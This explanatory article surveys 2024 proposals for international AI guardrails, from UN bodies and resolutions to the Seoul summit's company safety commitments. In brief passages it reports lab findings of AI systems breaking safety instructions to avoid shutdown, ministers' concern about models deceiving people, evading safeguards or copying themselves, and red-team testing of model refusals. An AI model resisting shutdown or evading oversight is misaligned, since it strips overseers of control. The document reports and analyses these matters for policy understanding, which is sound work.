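# International guardrails for artificial intelligence in 2024: the proposals and the obstacles to agreement

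## What the calls for guardrails in 2024 asked for

International guardrails for artificial intelligence (AI) are rules, limits and institutions that states set up to keep its development and use within agreed bounds. They range from binding treaties to promises that companies make at summits. In 2024 governments, international organisations and groups of scientists proposed about a dozen. Agreement depended on whether states with different priorities could share a framework, whether the United States and China would accept common limits, and whether anyone could check compliance.

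In early 2024 the World Economic Forum, the Geneva-based organisation that hosts the annual meeting of business and political leaders in Davos, published *The Global Risks Report 2024*, which ranked 34 dangers to the world and discussed how to respond to them. Marsh, an insurance broker whose parent company helped to produce the report, summarised its main request to states as "rapidly building guardrails for the most disruptive emerging risks", for example through agreements on the use of AI in conflict decisions.

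The Forum also collected broader proposals. National regulators would license the most powerful models, ration access to computing power by tier, watermark AI-generated content, and require developers to disclose incidents and submit to audits. At the international level, the Forum noted calls for a scientific body modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, and suggested that oversight could include a registry of crucial AI systems. It also warned that a licensing regime could entrench the companies that already dominate the market.

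### The survey behind the call

Between 4 September and 9 October 2023, the Forum surveyed 1,490 experts in its own networks from business, academia, government, international organisations and civil society. Respondents scored the severity of each risk from 1 to 7, and the Forum ranked the risks by average score. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 29th over a two-year horizon and 6th over a ten-year horizon, with a ten-year average score of 5.3.

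The low short-term rank understates the immediate worry about AI, much of which fell under misinformation and disinformation. That category ranked first over two years, and when respondents picked the most likely global crises of 2024, 53% chose AI-generated misinformation, second only to extreme weather.

The Forum asked a further question only of people who had rated a risk 6 or 7 over ten years. For AI, that was about half of those who scored it. They chose up to three of nine approaches that they thought had the most potential to drive action on the risk. Public awareness and education drew 58%, national and local regulation 54%, research and development 51%, and global treaties 48%. Treaties among a few states, which the Forum calls minilateral, drew 10%. The nine shares add up to 300%, so nearly everyone used all three choices, and choosing public education did not imply opposition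 to a treaty.

Respondents had more faith in treaties for risks involving weapons. 84% chose global treaties for biological, chemical or nuclear hazards, and 78% chose them for war between states. The leading example, the use of AI in conflict decisions, belongs partly with those risks, but the Forum's list had no separate entry for military AI, so the figures don't show how many respondents supported a treaty on it.

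The sample further limits the findings. About 56% of respondents lived in Europe or North America and 5% in Eastern Asia; 48% worked in the private sector and 12% in government. The survey shows what a well-connected and largely Western group feared and which tools it thought promising. It does not measure how likely the harms are, and it is poor evidence of what the public wants or what governments would sign. It also does not show a trend, because the Forum had only just separated AI from its broader category of frontier technologies.

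In a second poll, the Forum asked more than 11,000 business leaders in 113 economies for the five biggest threats to their own country over the next two years. Adverse outcomes of AI made the top five only in Benin, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Concern about AI as a hazard in its own right was mostly about the longer term.

### Four kinds of response

The Forum sorted responses to global risks by how much cooperation they need. It built on the work of the economist Scott Barrett, whose book *Why Cooperate?* (2007) is about global public goods, such as the eradication of a disease. No country can be excluded from the benefits of these goods, and one country's enjoyment of them doesn't leave less for others. As Anomaly (2009) explains in a review of the book, Barrett places such goods on a spectrum, from those that a single country can supply to those that need every country.

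*Localized strategies* are the least demanding category in the Forum's version. A state can carry them out alone, and they mainly prepare its own population for a risk, for example by teaching schoolchildren to recognise AI-generated falsehoods. *Breakthrough endeavours* are single efforts that benefit everyone, such as a new vaccine or the founding of the IPCC. An equivalent panel for AI would fall into this category, though the Forum thought it would need balanced representation and would have to work faster to be effective.

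*Collective actions* are the sum of many independent choices. If enough companies clean up their supply chains, labour standards improve worldwide without any agreement between them. The AI equivalent would be many developers each deciding to test their models before release. The Forum's last category, *cross-border coordination*, covers risks that only an agreement between states can address. The Forum included AI in lethal weapons and in nuclear decision-making in this category.

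Military aircraft often fly close to a rival's airspace to show resolve, and officers on both sides know the unwritten rules. An AI system might mistake such a flight for an attack and start a war by accident. The Forum observed that AI appeals to commanders of nuclear forces because it speeds up decisions. It could also, in theory, help one side find and destroy the weapons the other keeps for retaliation, and rivals would have almost no way to detect that such a system was being developed. However much it prepared locally, a state that kept AI out of its own forces would still be exposed to errors in other states' systems, and might fear that it had put itself at a disadvantage.

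The boundary between collective action and coordination is less firm than the scheme implies. Barrett's middle category, "aggregate effort", includes protecting the ozone layer and the climate, and states negotiated treaties on both because independent choices had not been enough. Voluntary testing by AI developers could also prove insufficient and require a negotiated agreement once one of them finds it profitable to stop.

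### Free riding, mutual restraint and the weakest link

Free riding means benefiting from others' efforts to reduce a risk without sharing the cost. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) applies the idea to AI. A developer that invests in safety pays the full cost, but everyone benefits, including its competitors. A company could therefore skip expensive safety research and rely on its rivals to do it, and a government could likewise leave regulation to other governments. If enough of them do this, there will be less safety than all of them would have preferred.

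Treaties can change this calculation, though not always. Anomaly retells Barrett's comparison of two environmental agreements. The Montreal Protocol, on chemicals that destroy ozone, imposed trade sanctions on states that stayed out once enough others had joined, which made free riding expensive. The Kyoto Protocol, on greenhouse gases, limited 38 wealthy countries and left more than 150 others able to free ride. Anomaly accepts the contrast but argues that it does not explain why states agreed to strict terms in one case and loose ones in the other. Cost explains much of the difference, because cheap substitutes existed for the ozone-destroying chemicals but not for fossil fuels. The corresponding question for AI is how much capability or revenue a state would give up by accepting a limit. The leading states have tended to assume that they would give up a great deal by accepting limits on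 the most advanced models.

Free riding is also not inevitable. Blomquist and colleagues point out that a few powerful states may gain enough from a public good to supply it themselves, whatever others do. The countries that lead in AI might set and enforce safety standards for their own reasons, and the rest of the world would benefit. Blomquist and colleagues also warn that competition between these states could undo part of the gain if they don't coordinate.

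Mutual restraint is an agreement between parties with a dangerous capability not to use or develop it. For example, two nuclear powers might each promise to keep AI out of the decision to launch. Each side fears being the only one to comply more than it minds the burden of complying, so a promise does little unless each has some reason to believe the other. The section on whether the United States and China can accept shared limits discusses the strategic logic.

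In a weakest-link problem, everyone's safety depends on the least careful party. Polio can't be eradicated if a single country fails to vaccinate. The Forum feared that open access to powerful AI tools could help people without specialist training create biological weapons. If so, strict controls in thirty countries would offer limited protection against a model released without safeguards in a thirty-first. The Forum's two remedies were to enforce minimum standards and to invest in the countries that might otherwise endanger the rest. The second gives rich states a selfish reason to pay for capacity-building, meaning help for countries that lack the skills, computing power or institutions to govern AI.

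A proposal can therefore suit one of these problems and do little for another. Money and training may strengthen a weak link, but they will not persuade a military power to give up an advantage. Anomaly cautions that the language of public goods works best for outcomes that everyone recognises as beneficial, and that Barrett stretches it when he applies it to contested matters such as a ban on therapeutic cloning. By that standard, the language clearly fits preventing an accidental nuclear war, but not rules about what AI systems may say or whose values they should reflect.

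### Frontier AI and the other disruptive technologies

Many of the 2024 proposals apply only to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. General-purpose models can do many tasks, such as writing, programming, translating and analysing images, whereas older systems did one. A model at the frontier in January 2024 was ordinary two years later, so rules that use the term need a test for which models it covers. Some base the test on the amount of computing power used to train the model.

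The Forum used the similar phrase "frontier technologies" differently, to mean quantum computing, biotechnology, geoengineering and brain-computer interfaces. Calls for guardrails on "emerging disruptive technologies" usually cover several of these, though their dangers differ considerably. A powerful enough quantum computer could break the encryption that protects banks and medical records, and criminals have already begun stealing encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. Geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, could shift rainfall in neighbouring countries, and one state or even one company could attempt it without permission.

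Respondents ranked this group last of the 34 risks over two years and 24th over ten. But 56% of those who rated it severe chose global treaties as a promising approach, a larger share than for AI. Diplomats still focused more on AI, and most of the 2024 proposals concerned AI alone.

### Binding and voluntary instruments

A binding instrument creates legal duties for the states that accept it, while a voluntary commitment is a public promise that a state or company can break without legal penalty. A document's title does not reliably show which of the two it is. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, a treaty in the broad sense is a written agreement between states or international organisations, under international law, by which the parties intend to create legal rights and duties. Negotiators often choose the word "declaration" to show that they do not intend to create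 any, as with the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment. But the Joint Declaration of 1984, in which Britain and China settled the future of Hong Kong, is a treaty.

Voluntary texts can also become binding over time. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights was not binding in 1948, but the United Nations cites it as a case in which provisions later became binding as customary law, the rules that states come to accept through long practice. Supporters of voluntary AI commitments can point to this history, though it doesn't show how long such a change would take.

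A treaty usually passes through four stages:

1. *Adoption* fixes the text. At an international conference this normally takes a vote of two thirds of the states present, unless they agree on another rule.
2. *Signature* shows that a state is willing to continue. Where a treaty requires ratification, as the International Atomic Energy Agency explains in its *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*, signing does not yet bind the state to the treaty's terms. It does oblige the state to refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose.
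3. *Ratification* is the formal act by which a state consents to be bound, in many countries after a vote in parliament.
4. *Entry into force* is the moment at which, in the definition used by DIRCO, South Africa's foreign ministry, the treaty becomes legally binding. The text itself normally sets the condition, often a minimum number of ratifications.

Moving from one stage to the next can take years. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which codifies these rules, dates from 1969 but did not enter into force until 1980. Leading AI products change within months, so a delay that long is a serious argument for voluntary commitments. The argument against them is that promises without legal force are easiest to drop when keeping them becomes a competitive disadvantage.

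### The main proposals of 2024

Nearly all the proposals of 2024 took the quicker, non-binding route. Resolutions of the United Nations (UN) General Assembly are recommendations, and statements by scientists bind nobody. That includes the statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which brought Chinese and Western researchers together in Venice. Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares that meeting to the 1955 manifesto of Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell against nuclear weapons. Only the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, produced a treaty.

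| Date in 2024 | Proposal and sponsor | Legal status | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| March and September | Beijing and Venice statements, International Dialogues on AI Safety | Expert statements | Red lines and safety checks for advanced AI |
| 21 March | UN General Assembly resolution led by the United States | Non-binding | Safe and trustworthy AI for sustainable development |
| 2 May | Hiroshima Process Friends Group, launched by Japan | Voluntary | Wider support for the G7's guidance to AI developers |
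| 17 May | Framework Convention on AI, Council of Europe | Binding on states that ratify | AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law |
| 21–22 May | Seoul summit texts, South Korea and the United Kingdom | Voluntary | Safety commitments by companies; cooperation among states |
| 1 July | UN General Assembly resolution led by China | Non-binding | Capacity-building for developing countries |
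| July | Continental AI Strategy, African Union | Non-binding | AI for African development |
| 10 September | Blueprint for Action on military AI, South Korea and co-hosts | Non-binding | Responsible military use of AI |
| 19 September | *Governing AI for Humanity*, UN advisory body | Expert recommendations | New UN institutions for AI |
| 22 September | Global Digital Compact, UN member states | Non-binding | A scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI |
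| 16 November | Statement by the leaders of the United States and China | Political statement | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons |
| 2 December | UN General Assembly resolution led by Austria | Non-binding | Further talks on lethal autonomous weapons |

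## One framework for all states under the United Nations

Five of the twelve proposals in the table came through the United Nations. One, Austria's resolution, dealt with weapons. The other four shared the broader idea that rules for AI should come from a body in which every state has a seat.

### The case for universal rules

In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, set up a group of experts, the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, to recommend how the world should govern AI. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), made the fullest case for a universal approach. The group had 39 members from 33 countries, according to the United Nations' *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024). They served as individuals rather than as delegates of governments or companies, and no member had to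 endorse every point in the report.

The argument for a single framework starts with the fact that AI crosses borders. The minerals and training data behind a system come from many countries, and a company can offer one general-purpose model almost everywhere, but national laws apply only within each country. A government can regulate how its hospitals use a foreign model, but it has little control over the developer. The advisory body observed that leading AI companies often have more direct influence over what people do with AI than most countries acting alone.

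The advisory body argued that without a framework that includes everyone, governments and companies may cut corners on safety and rights to keep up with rivals. It also expected that any small group of states would find AI harder to control as the technology spread. This weakest-link problem is an argument for wide membership.

According to a footnote in the advisory body's report, however, the cost of building a system of a given ability falls over time, while the cost of building the most advanced systems rises. Wide membership therefore matters most for abilities that are already cheap to build. For frontier models, which a few companies in a few countries build, an agreement among far fewer states could achieve much of what a universal one would.

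The rest of the case for a single UN framework is about fairness. AI will affect people everywhere, but most of their governments had no part in writing the early rules. The advisory body accepted that small groups make sense at an early stage, when states are still experimenting, but it thought that stage was ending.

### Seven states in every initiative, 118 in none

To show who had been left out, the advisory body took seven international AI initiatives from outside the UN and checked which states had endorsed each one:

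- the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich democracies (2019)
- the AI principles of the G20 group of large economies (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
- the ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- a statement by G7 ministers (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration, from the first AI safety summit (2023)
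- the ministerial declaration from the Seoul summit (2024)

Seven countries had joined all seven: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Another 118 had joined none, most of them in the Global South, the political grouping of developing countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. The 118 included 48 of the 54 African states, 44 of the 54 in the UN's Asia-Pacific group, 25 of the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and 1 of the 23 in Eastern Europe. All 29 states in the group that covers Western Europe and its allies had joined at least one.

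The figure of seven is partly an artefact of the sample. Only G7 members could endorse a G7 statement, so no other country could have joined all seven initiatives. Removing the G7 statement would not change the figure of 118, because every G7 member had also joined the other six initiatives.

The advisory body's sample excluded UN texts, including two General Assembly resolutions from 2024 and the 2021 ethics recommendation of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency. It also excluded regional agreements, and it did not count a country as a participant merely because the European Union or the African Union had taken part. An African state that had helped to write the African Union's AI strategy could therefore appear among the 118. The count supports the claim that most states were missing from the main forums that span several regions, but not that they had no AI rules or no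 voice anywhere.

Endorsement is also a crude measure of influence, since a country may sign a text that others drafted. The same count is a tally of co-signatures, according to a draft slide put online by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, and the 118 absent states included nine of the top 60 AI nations. Most of the absent states were thus users of AI rather than leading producers. A sceptic could conclude that their absence did little harm to rules aimed at developers. The advisory body would answer that users bear the consequences and deserve a say.

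Some of these initiatives, including the OECD principles and the Council of Europe convention, were open to other countries. But the advisory body doubted that enough countries would join quickly enough to keep pace with the technology.

### The seven recommendations

The advisory body proposed seven new arrangements, all of which it described as "light". They would inform governments, bring them together or help them with funding. None would give the UN power to inspect an AI model or stop anyone from building one.

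The advisory body's first proposal was an international scientific panel, modelled on the IPCC and the UN's scientific committee on atomic radiation. Independent experts would publish an annual report on what AI can do, where the risks lie and where scientists disagree, along with shorter quarterly digests and special reports on new dangers. The panel would narrow the knowledge gap between companies with expensive AI laboratories and everyone else.

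Governments would discuss the panel's findings in a policy dialogue held twice a year alongside existing UN meetings. One session would focus on opportunities and the other on risks. States could compare their rules and voluntarily report AI incidents that had overwhelmed their own agencies.

A standards exchange would keep a register of AI definitions and standards, compare them and identify gaps. Standards specify how to build or measure something, and the number of AI standards from the main international bodies rose from 3 in 2018 to 117 by mid-2024. But these bodies had no shared definitions of basic terms such as "safety", "fairness" and "transparency", so two companies could both meet a safety standard and mean different things by "safety".

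Three recommendations concerned resources. A network of UN-affiliated centres would train officials and lend researchers data and compute, the processing power used to train or run AI. A global fund would support countries that could not otherwise obtain these resources. A data framework would set common terms for recording where training data came from and for sharing it across borders, for example through trusts that hold data on behalf of a community. The framework would not create new legal rights over data.

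The advisory body estimated that building capacity worldwide would take $350 million to $1 billion a year, including donated services. That was less than 1% of private investment in AI in 2023, but large compared with similar UN funds. Since 2017, the Joint SDG Fund, which supports the UN's development goals, had paid out $223 million and received $83,155 from private donors. The advisory body wanted to put "a floor under the AI divide", but did not promise poor countries the most advanced computing, which even rich ones struggled to buy.

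Finally, a small AI office in the UN Secretariat would support the other six and report directly to the Secretary-General. The advisory body also discussed an international AI agency with stronger powers, but left it as an option for when the risks became more acute.

Global Partners Digital (GPD), a human rights organisation that had followed the process closely, found the advisory body's final report disappointing. GPD's *The Final Report of HLAB-AI* (2024) contrasts it with the interim report of December 2023, in which the body put more weight on harmonising rules and promised to work out which functions the world needed before designing institutions. GPD thought the final version mostly filled gaps in existing arrangements. It wanted the UN to build up risk monitoring and common standards before widening access to AI, and feared that outside groups would find a central office in New York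 harder to influence than the scattered UN forums where they already had a place.

The choice of light institutions reflected what the advisory body heard in its consultations. Some organisations asked for a new body with "muscle and teeth". But it also heard that monitoring and enforcement would first require treaty obligations, and that nobody had yet made the case for them in AI.

### Two resolutions with different priorities

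The General Assembly had by then adopted two AI resolutions, both without a vote. The United States introduced resolution 78/265 in March 2024, with more than 120 co-sponsors, including China. China introduced resolution 78/311 that July, with more than 140 co-sponsors and American support. Each country supported the other's resolution even though the two texts focused on different problems.

The American resolution is about "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. It calls on states to avoid or stop using AI systems that cannot operate in line with international human rights law, and it affirms that people have the same rights online as offline. It also encourages help for developing countries, which is the main subject of the Chinese resolution. The Chinese resolution calls for cooperation on skills, infrastructure and access. It also calls for a fair, open and non-discriminatory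 business environment, which reads as an indirect criticism of American export controls on advanced chips.

The American resolution is the weaker of the two on assistance, which it encourages without promising any amount, and on export controls, which it does not address. The Chinese resolution contains much less about what governments should not do with AI. Both cover only non-military uses of AI, and neither requires developers to test frontier models, creates an institution or commits money. Both were easy for the United States and China to support because neither required them to give anything up.

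The advisory body was more hopeful. In its view, the leading AI nations had acknowledged the gap in representation, and the UN could be the place to close it. The two resolutions at least show that in 2024 both the United States and China saw value in winning the support of the wider UN membership.

### The Global Digital Compact

World leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact at a UN summit on 22 September 2024, three days after the advisory body published its final report. The Compact covers internet access, data and online safety as well as AI, and is an annex to a longer agreement, the Pact for the Future. Its negotiators had worked with the advisory body's interim ideas for months, so the text already included several of the recommendations.

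Late drafts went through a silence procedure, under which a text stands unless a state objects by a deadline. Objections kept the negotiations open into September. At the summit, Russia proposed a last-minute amendment to the Pact, with the support of Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea and Syria. The amendment stated that the UN should not intervene in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction. The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African states, moved that the Assembly take no action on the amendment. The motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions, and the Assembly then adopted the Pact and the Compact without a vote.

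The 143 delegations were deciding whether to reopen a package that covered development finance, peacekeeping and reform of the Security Council as well as AI, so their votes were not specifically for AI governance. Still, the African group, most of whose members had been absent from the earlier AI initiatives, led the defence of the package.

The Compact took up two of the seven recommendations almost directly and diluted the rest.

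| Recommendation | Treatment in the Compact |
|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Agreed, with details to follow |
| Policy dialogue | Agreed, with details to follow |
| Standards exchange | A call for standards bodies to work together; no exchange |
| Capacity network | Support for training and partnerships; no defined network |
| Global fund | A request that the Secretary-General propose voluntary financing options |
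| Data framework | A UN working group to discuss data governance |
| AI office | A request for a proposal for an office on digital technology in general |

The two proposals that survived were also the easiest to set up. Funding and data sharing would have required states to give something up, and the Compact called for more study of both.

### The terms that states set in 2025

Costa Rica and Spain led the talks on how the panel and the dialogue would work. The General Assembly adopted the resulting resolution, 79/325, by consensus on 26 August 2025. *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025), by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, sets out the terms and traces how they changed.

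The panel has 40 members and publishes one summary report a year. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel may describe what would follow from different choices but may not tell governments which to make. The dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, though the advisory body had wanted two meetings. Both depend on the UN's existing resources, with voluntary contributions to help delegates from developing countries travel.

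The largest change was that states removed, in stages, the dialogue's negotiated outcome, which was the part of the process most likely to lead to commitments. A June 2025 draft called for a General Assembly resolution on AI governance, which proved contentious. The July draft replaced it with a negotiated declaration of common understandings. The final text has neither. Instead, the co-chairs of the second dialogue, in 2027, will consult governments on "common understandings on priority areas" and pass the results to a review of the Compact.

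The two largest blocs were satisfied for different reasons. According to the United Nations' meeting summary, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, Iraq's delegate said the Group of 77 and China, a coalition of developing countries, had shown "considerable flexibility" but still regarded capacity-building and real participation as its core priorities. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, stressed the panel's scientific independence and the role of groups outside government.

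The consensus ended when the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members on 12 February 2026. The United States, which by then rejected a UN role in governing AI, asked for a recorded vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports 117 votes in favour and 2 against, from the United States and Paraguay. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to its Russian expert, citing the expert's links to a state-owned bank.

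### What the panel found

The panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Eight of the 40 members come from Africa. China, Germany and the United States have two each, and no other country has more than one. The panel's membership, at least, answers the complaint that 118 countries were left out of the major AI governance initiatives outside the UN.

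In its preliminary report of July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) drew on existing research to report that the United States had about 75% of the computing power among the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. The panel also reported that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems could complete had been doubling every four to seven months. It found no reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and noted that some systems had broken their safety instructions in laboratory tests to avoid shutdown. Most countries, including many rich ones, lacked the expertise to assess frontier models.

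Some findings came from places that earlier reports on AI safety had rarely examined. The panel found that over 1,000 languages had the speakers and data to support useful AI tools, but developers had not served them. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation had turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". A clinic that relies on such a translation faces a safety problem, even if no frontier model is involved. The example supports the universalist claim that wider membership changes what counts as a risk.

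The panel also identified more than 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to company codes of ethics, and found that their effectiveness was rarely measured. There is little evidence on which kinds of rule reduce harm, so confident claims on every side, including the UN's, are weakly supported.

Resolution 79/325 confines the panel to civilian matters, so it cannot assess autonomous weapons or AI in nuclear command, where the case for agreement between states is especially strong. The co-chairs also declined to recommend policies, arguing that this would politicise the evidence, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), written for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank.

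### The first Global Dialogue

Governments discussed the report in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to the co-chairs' summary, as described in CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*, there were more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries. That is fewer than the 193 nations that Guterres welcomed in Geneva, but far more than had attended any AI safety summit.

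Guterres later noted that 111 of the participating countries had never before taken part in a discussion on AI. Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with the two resolutions of 2024, which the whole General Assembly had adopted. If Guterres meant specialised forums such as the Bletchley and Seoul summits, his figure is close to the advisory body's 118, and most of those 118 states probably came to Geneva.

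The organisers had spent six months collecting views and received over 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first. Most other groups, including companies, researchers and civil society, put safety first. A forum that represents all governments may well, therefore, spend more time on skills and access than on frontier safety. Many states see skills and access as the forum's purpose, but for those who came to the UN seeking limits on dangerous systems, this emphasis is a drawback of including every state.

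Guterres tried to join the two agendas in *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*. He asked for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of evaluating them, and urged states to pay for capacity. More than 20 countries had nominated centres for a UN-supported network, which revived one of the advisory body's recommendations. The global fund had moved more slowly. Almost two years after the Compact asked for financing options, Guterres was only about to send his recommendations to the General Assembly. He called public investment in AI capacity for developing countries "a rounding error" compared with private spending on AI infrastructure.

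In its statement *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the South Centre, a Geneva-based research organisation of developing countries, also asked for commitments backed by financing and measurable progress.

The meeting produced a summary by its co-chairs, not an agreement between states. Experts were divided at a private discussion two weeks later, which Tanner and colleagues reported without naming the speakers. Several thought that the Geneva meeting had given governments in the Global South their first real chance to shape AI governance, and that the panel had extended the UN's work from capacity-building into safety. Others found the talks abstract and could not see clearly what they would lead to. Participants also noted that panel members serve for three years, but states have so far authorised only one more session of the dialogue.

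### Evidence first, obligations later

Critics of the UN track can point out that nothing the UN has adopted on AI since 2024 binds developers. In 2024 the advisory body counted 29 documents from the UN and related organisations that dealt specifically with AI in particular fields, and none was binding. The Compact and resolution 79/325 added institutions but no duties for states or companies.

Supporters reply that states cannot agree on limits before they agree on the facts. The advisory body wanted the panel to inform the dialogue as the IPCC informs the UN's climate conferences. The history of climate negotiations partly supports this approach. The IPCC published its first assessment in 1990, and states adopted a framework convention on climate change two years later. Shared evidence gave negotiators a common starting point, but it did not settle who should cut emissions or by how much,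 as the gaps in the later Kyoto Protocol showed.

AI allows less time for that sequence. The panel describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence to make good decisions, but may have lost the chance to act by the time they have it. An annual report can be out of date on frontier abilities within months. The reply is therefore persuasive as an account of how treaties come about, but much less persuasive as a reason to wait for the process to finish. Guterres did not use it that way. His message to governments at the launch of the panel's report was "Do not wait," according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026).

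In November 2026, at the end of a summit in Barbados, Guterres called on states to begin talks on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), states would agree on safety measures and standards and test AI systems in similar ways. The framework would also set minimum rules on transparency, place advanced models under independent evaluation and oversight, and help every country carry out its part. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) adds that he wanted states to develop the framework within a year and to be more open about serious incidents and near misses.

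The proposed oversight of advanced models goes well beyond the 2024 recommendations, which deliberately left out monitoring and enforcement. The proposal also combines safety with assistance, which gives developing countries a reason to support it. As Guterres presented it, though, the framework had no settled legal form, and it was unclear who would carry out the evaluations. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) describes a modest starting point, in which countries would first agree on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight.

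Even that would need the cooperation of the countries where the developers are based. The panel estimates that the United States and China together hold about 90% of the computing power. Most UN members could adopt a framework without either country and use it to set conditions for the AI systems they buy, but they would still need permission to inspect a model in an American or Chinese laboratory. One speaker at the July discussion thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions rather than write new frameworks.

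Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to meet the one-year deadline. The second dialogue will be held in New York in May 2027, when its co-chairs are to seek common understandings in place of the negotiated declaration. States can then decide, in the review of the Compact, whether to continue the panel and the dialogue.

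## Voluntary agreements among the leading AI states and companies

While UN members were negotiating the terms of their panel and dialogue, a smaller group of governments was already working with the companies that build frontier AI. They met at AI summits and in the G7 and the OECD, and all their agreements were voluntary.

### The case for a small group

If the gravest dangers come from frontier models, the few governments whose companies build them can act without waiting for everyone else. They can also move faster. The network of testing institutes that governments announced in Seoul in May 2024 held its first meeting six months later, whereas the UN took almost seventeen months to appoint the members of a scientific panel after agreeing to create it.

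Secrecy is another reason to keep the group small. Evaluators who test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon need detailed knowledge of such weapons, and their results could help an attacker. A government might share that material with a few trusted partners, but probably not with 192 other states.

The argument depends on who is in the group. The UN panel estimated that China had about 15% of the computing power, and Chinese companies release capable models that anyone can download. A group without China can improve safety among its own developers, but it cannot set limits for all frontier developers.

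### Bletchley and Seoul

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. They acknowledged that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm and agreed to study the risks together, but set no rules. Britain and the United States also announced the first AI safety institutes, which TIME reported were meant to give the two governments the technical capacity to evaluate cutting-edge models themselves.

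South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit, in Seoul, on 21 and 22 May 2024. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by the Australian government, contains the three texts that governments agreed on there.

The *Seoul Declaration* treats safety, innovation and inclusivity as connected goals, calls for national rules that work together, and recognises that frontier developers have a particular responsibility. Its signatories were the leaders of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union.

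In an annex, the *Seoul Statement of Intent*, the same leaders proposed technical cooperation: sharing information about models' capabilities and risks, monitoring safety incidents, exchanging tests and datasets, and building an international network for this work. The wording gave them wide discretion, since it said only that cooperation "may include" these steps, several of them "where appropriate".

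Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union agreed to the *Seoul Ministerial Statement* the next day. The 27 were the ten countries from the leaders' declaration plus Chile, India, Indonesia, Israel, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates. China had signed at Bletchley but is on neither Seoul list.

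The ministers were more specific than the leaders about the risks. They said a model could give meaningful help to non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, or could escape human oversight by deceiving people, getting around its safeguards or copying itself without permission. They planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which such risks would become severe without precautions, and aimed to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented this plan as a first step towards global standards.

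### What sixteen companies promised

The companies' text had the firmest promise of the summit. The British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The original signatories, as listed in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), came from six countries:

- **United States:** Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI
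- **South Korea:** Naver and Samsung Electronics
- **United Arab Emirates:** G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute
- **Canada:** Cohere
- **China:** Zhipu.ai
- **France:** Mistral AI

Each company undertook to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the French summit. Under its framework, a company would:

1. assess a model's risks before release and, as appropriate, before and during training;
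2. set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and explain how it chose them;
3. describe the safeguards that would keep the risk below those thresholds, such as changes to the model's behaviour or better protection against theft;
4. set out what it would do if a model reached a threshold, and continue only if it judged that the remaining risk would stay below it.

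If no safeguard was good enough, the companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

A company might set its threshold at a model that could guide an untrained person through making a known biological weapon. If its testers find that a new model can do this, the company trains the model to refuse such requests and adds filters, and the testers try to get past these safeguards. If they fail, the company can release the model. If they keep succeeding and the company has no better safeguard, it has promised not to release the model. It has also promised to stop developing the model if development itself is too dangerous, for instance because the company can't protect the model from theft.

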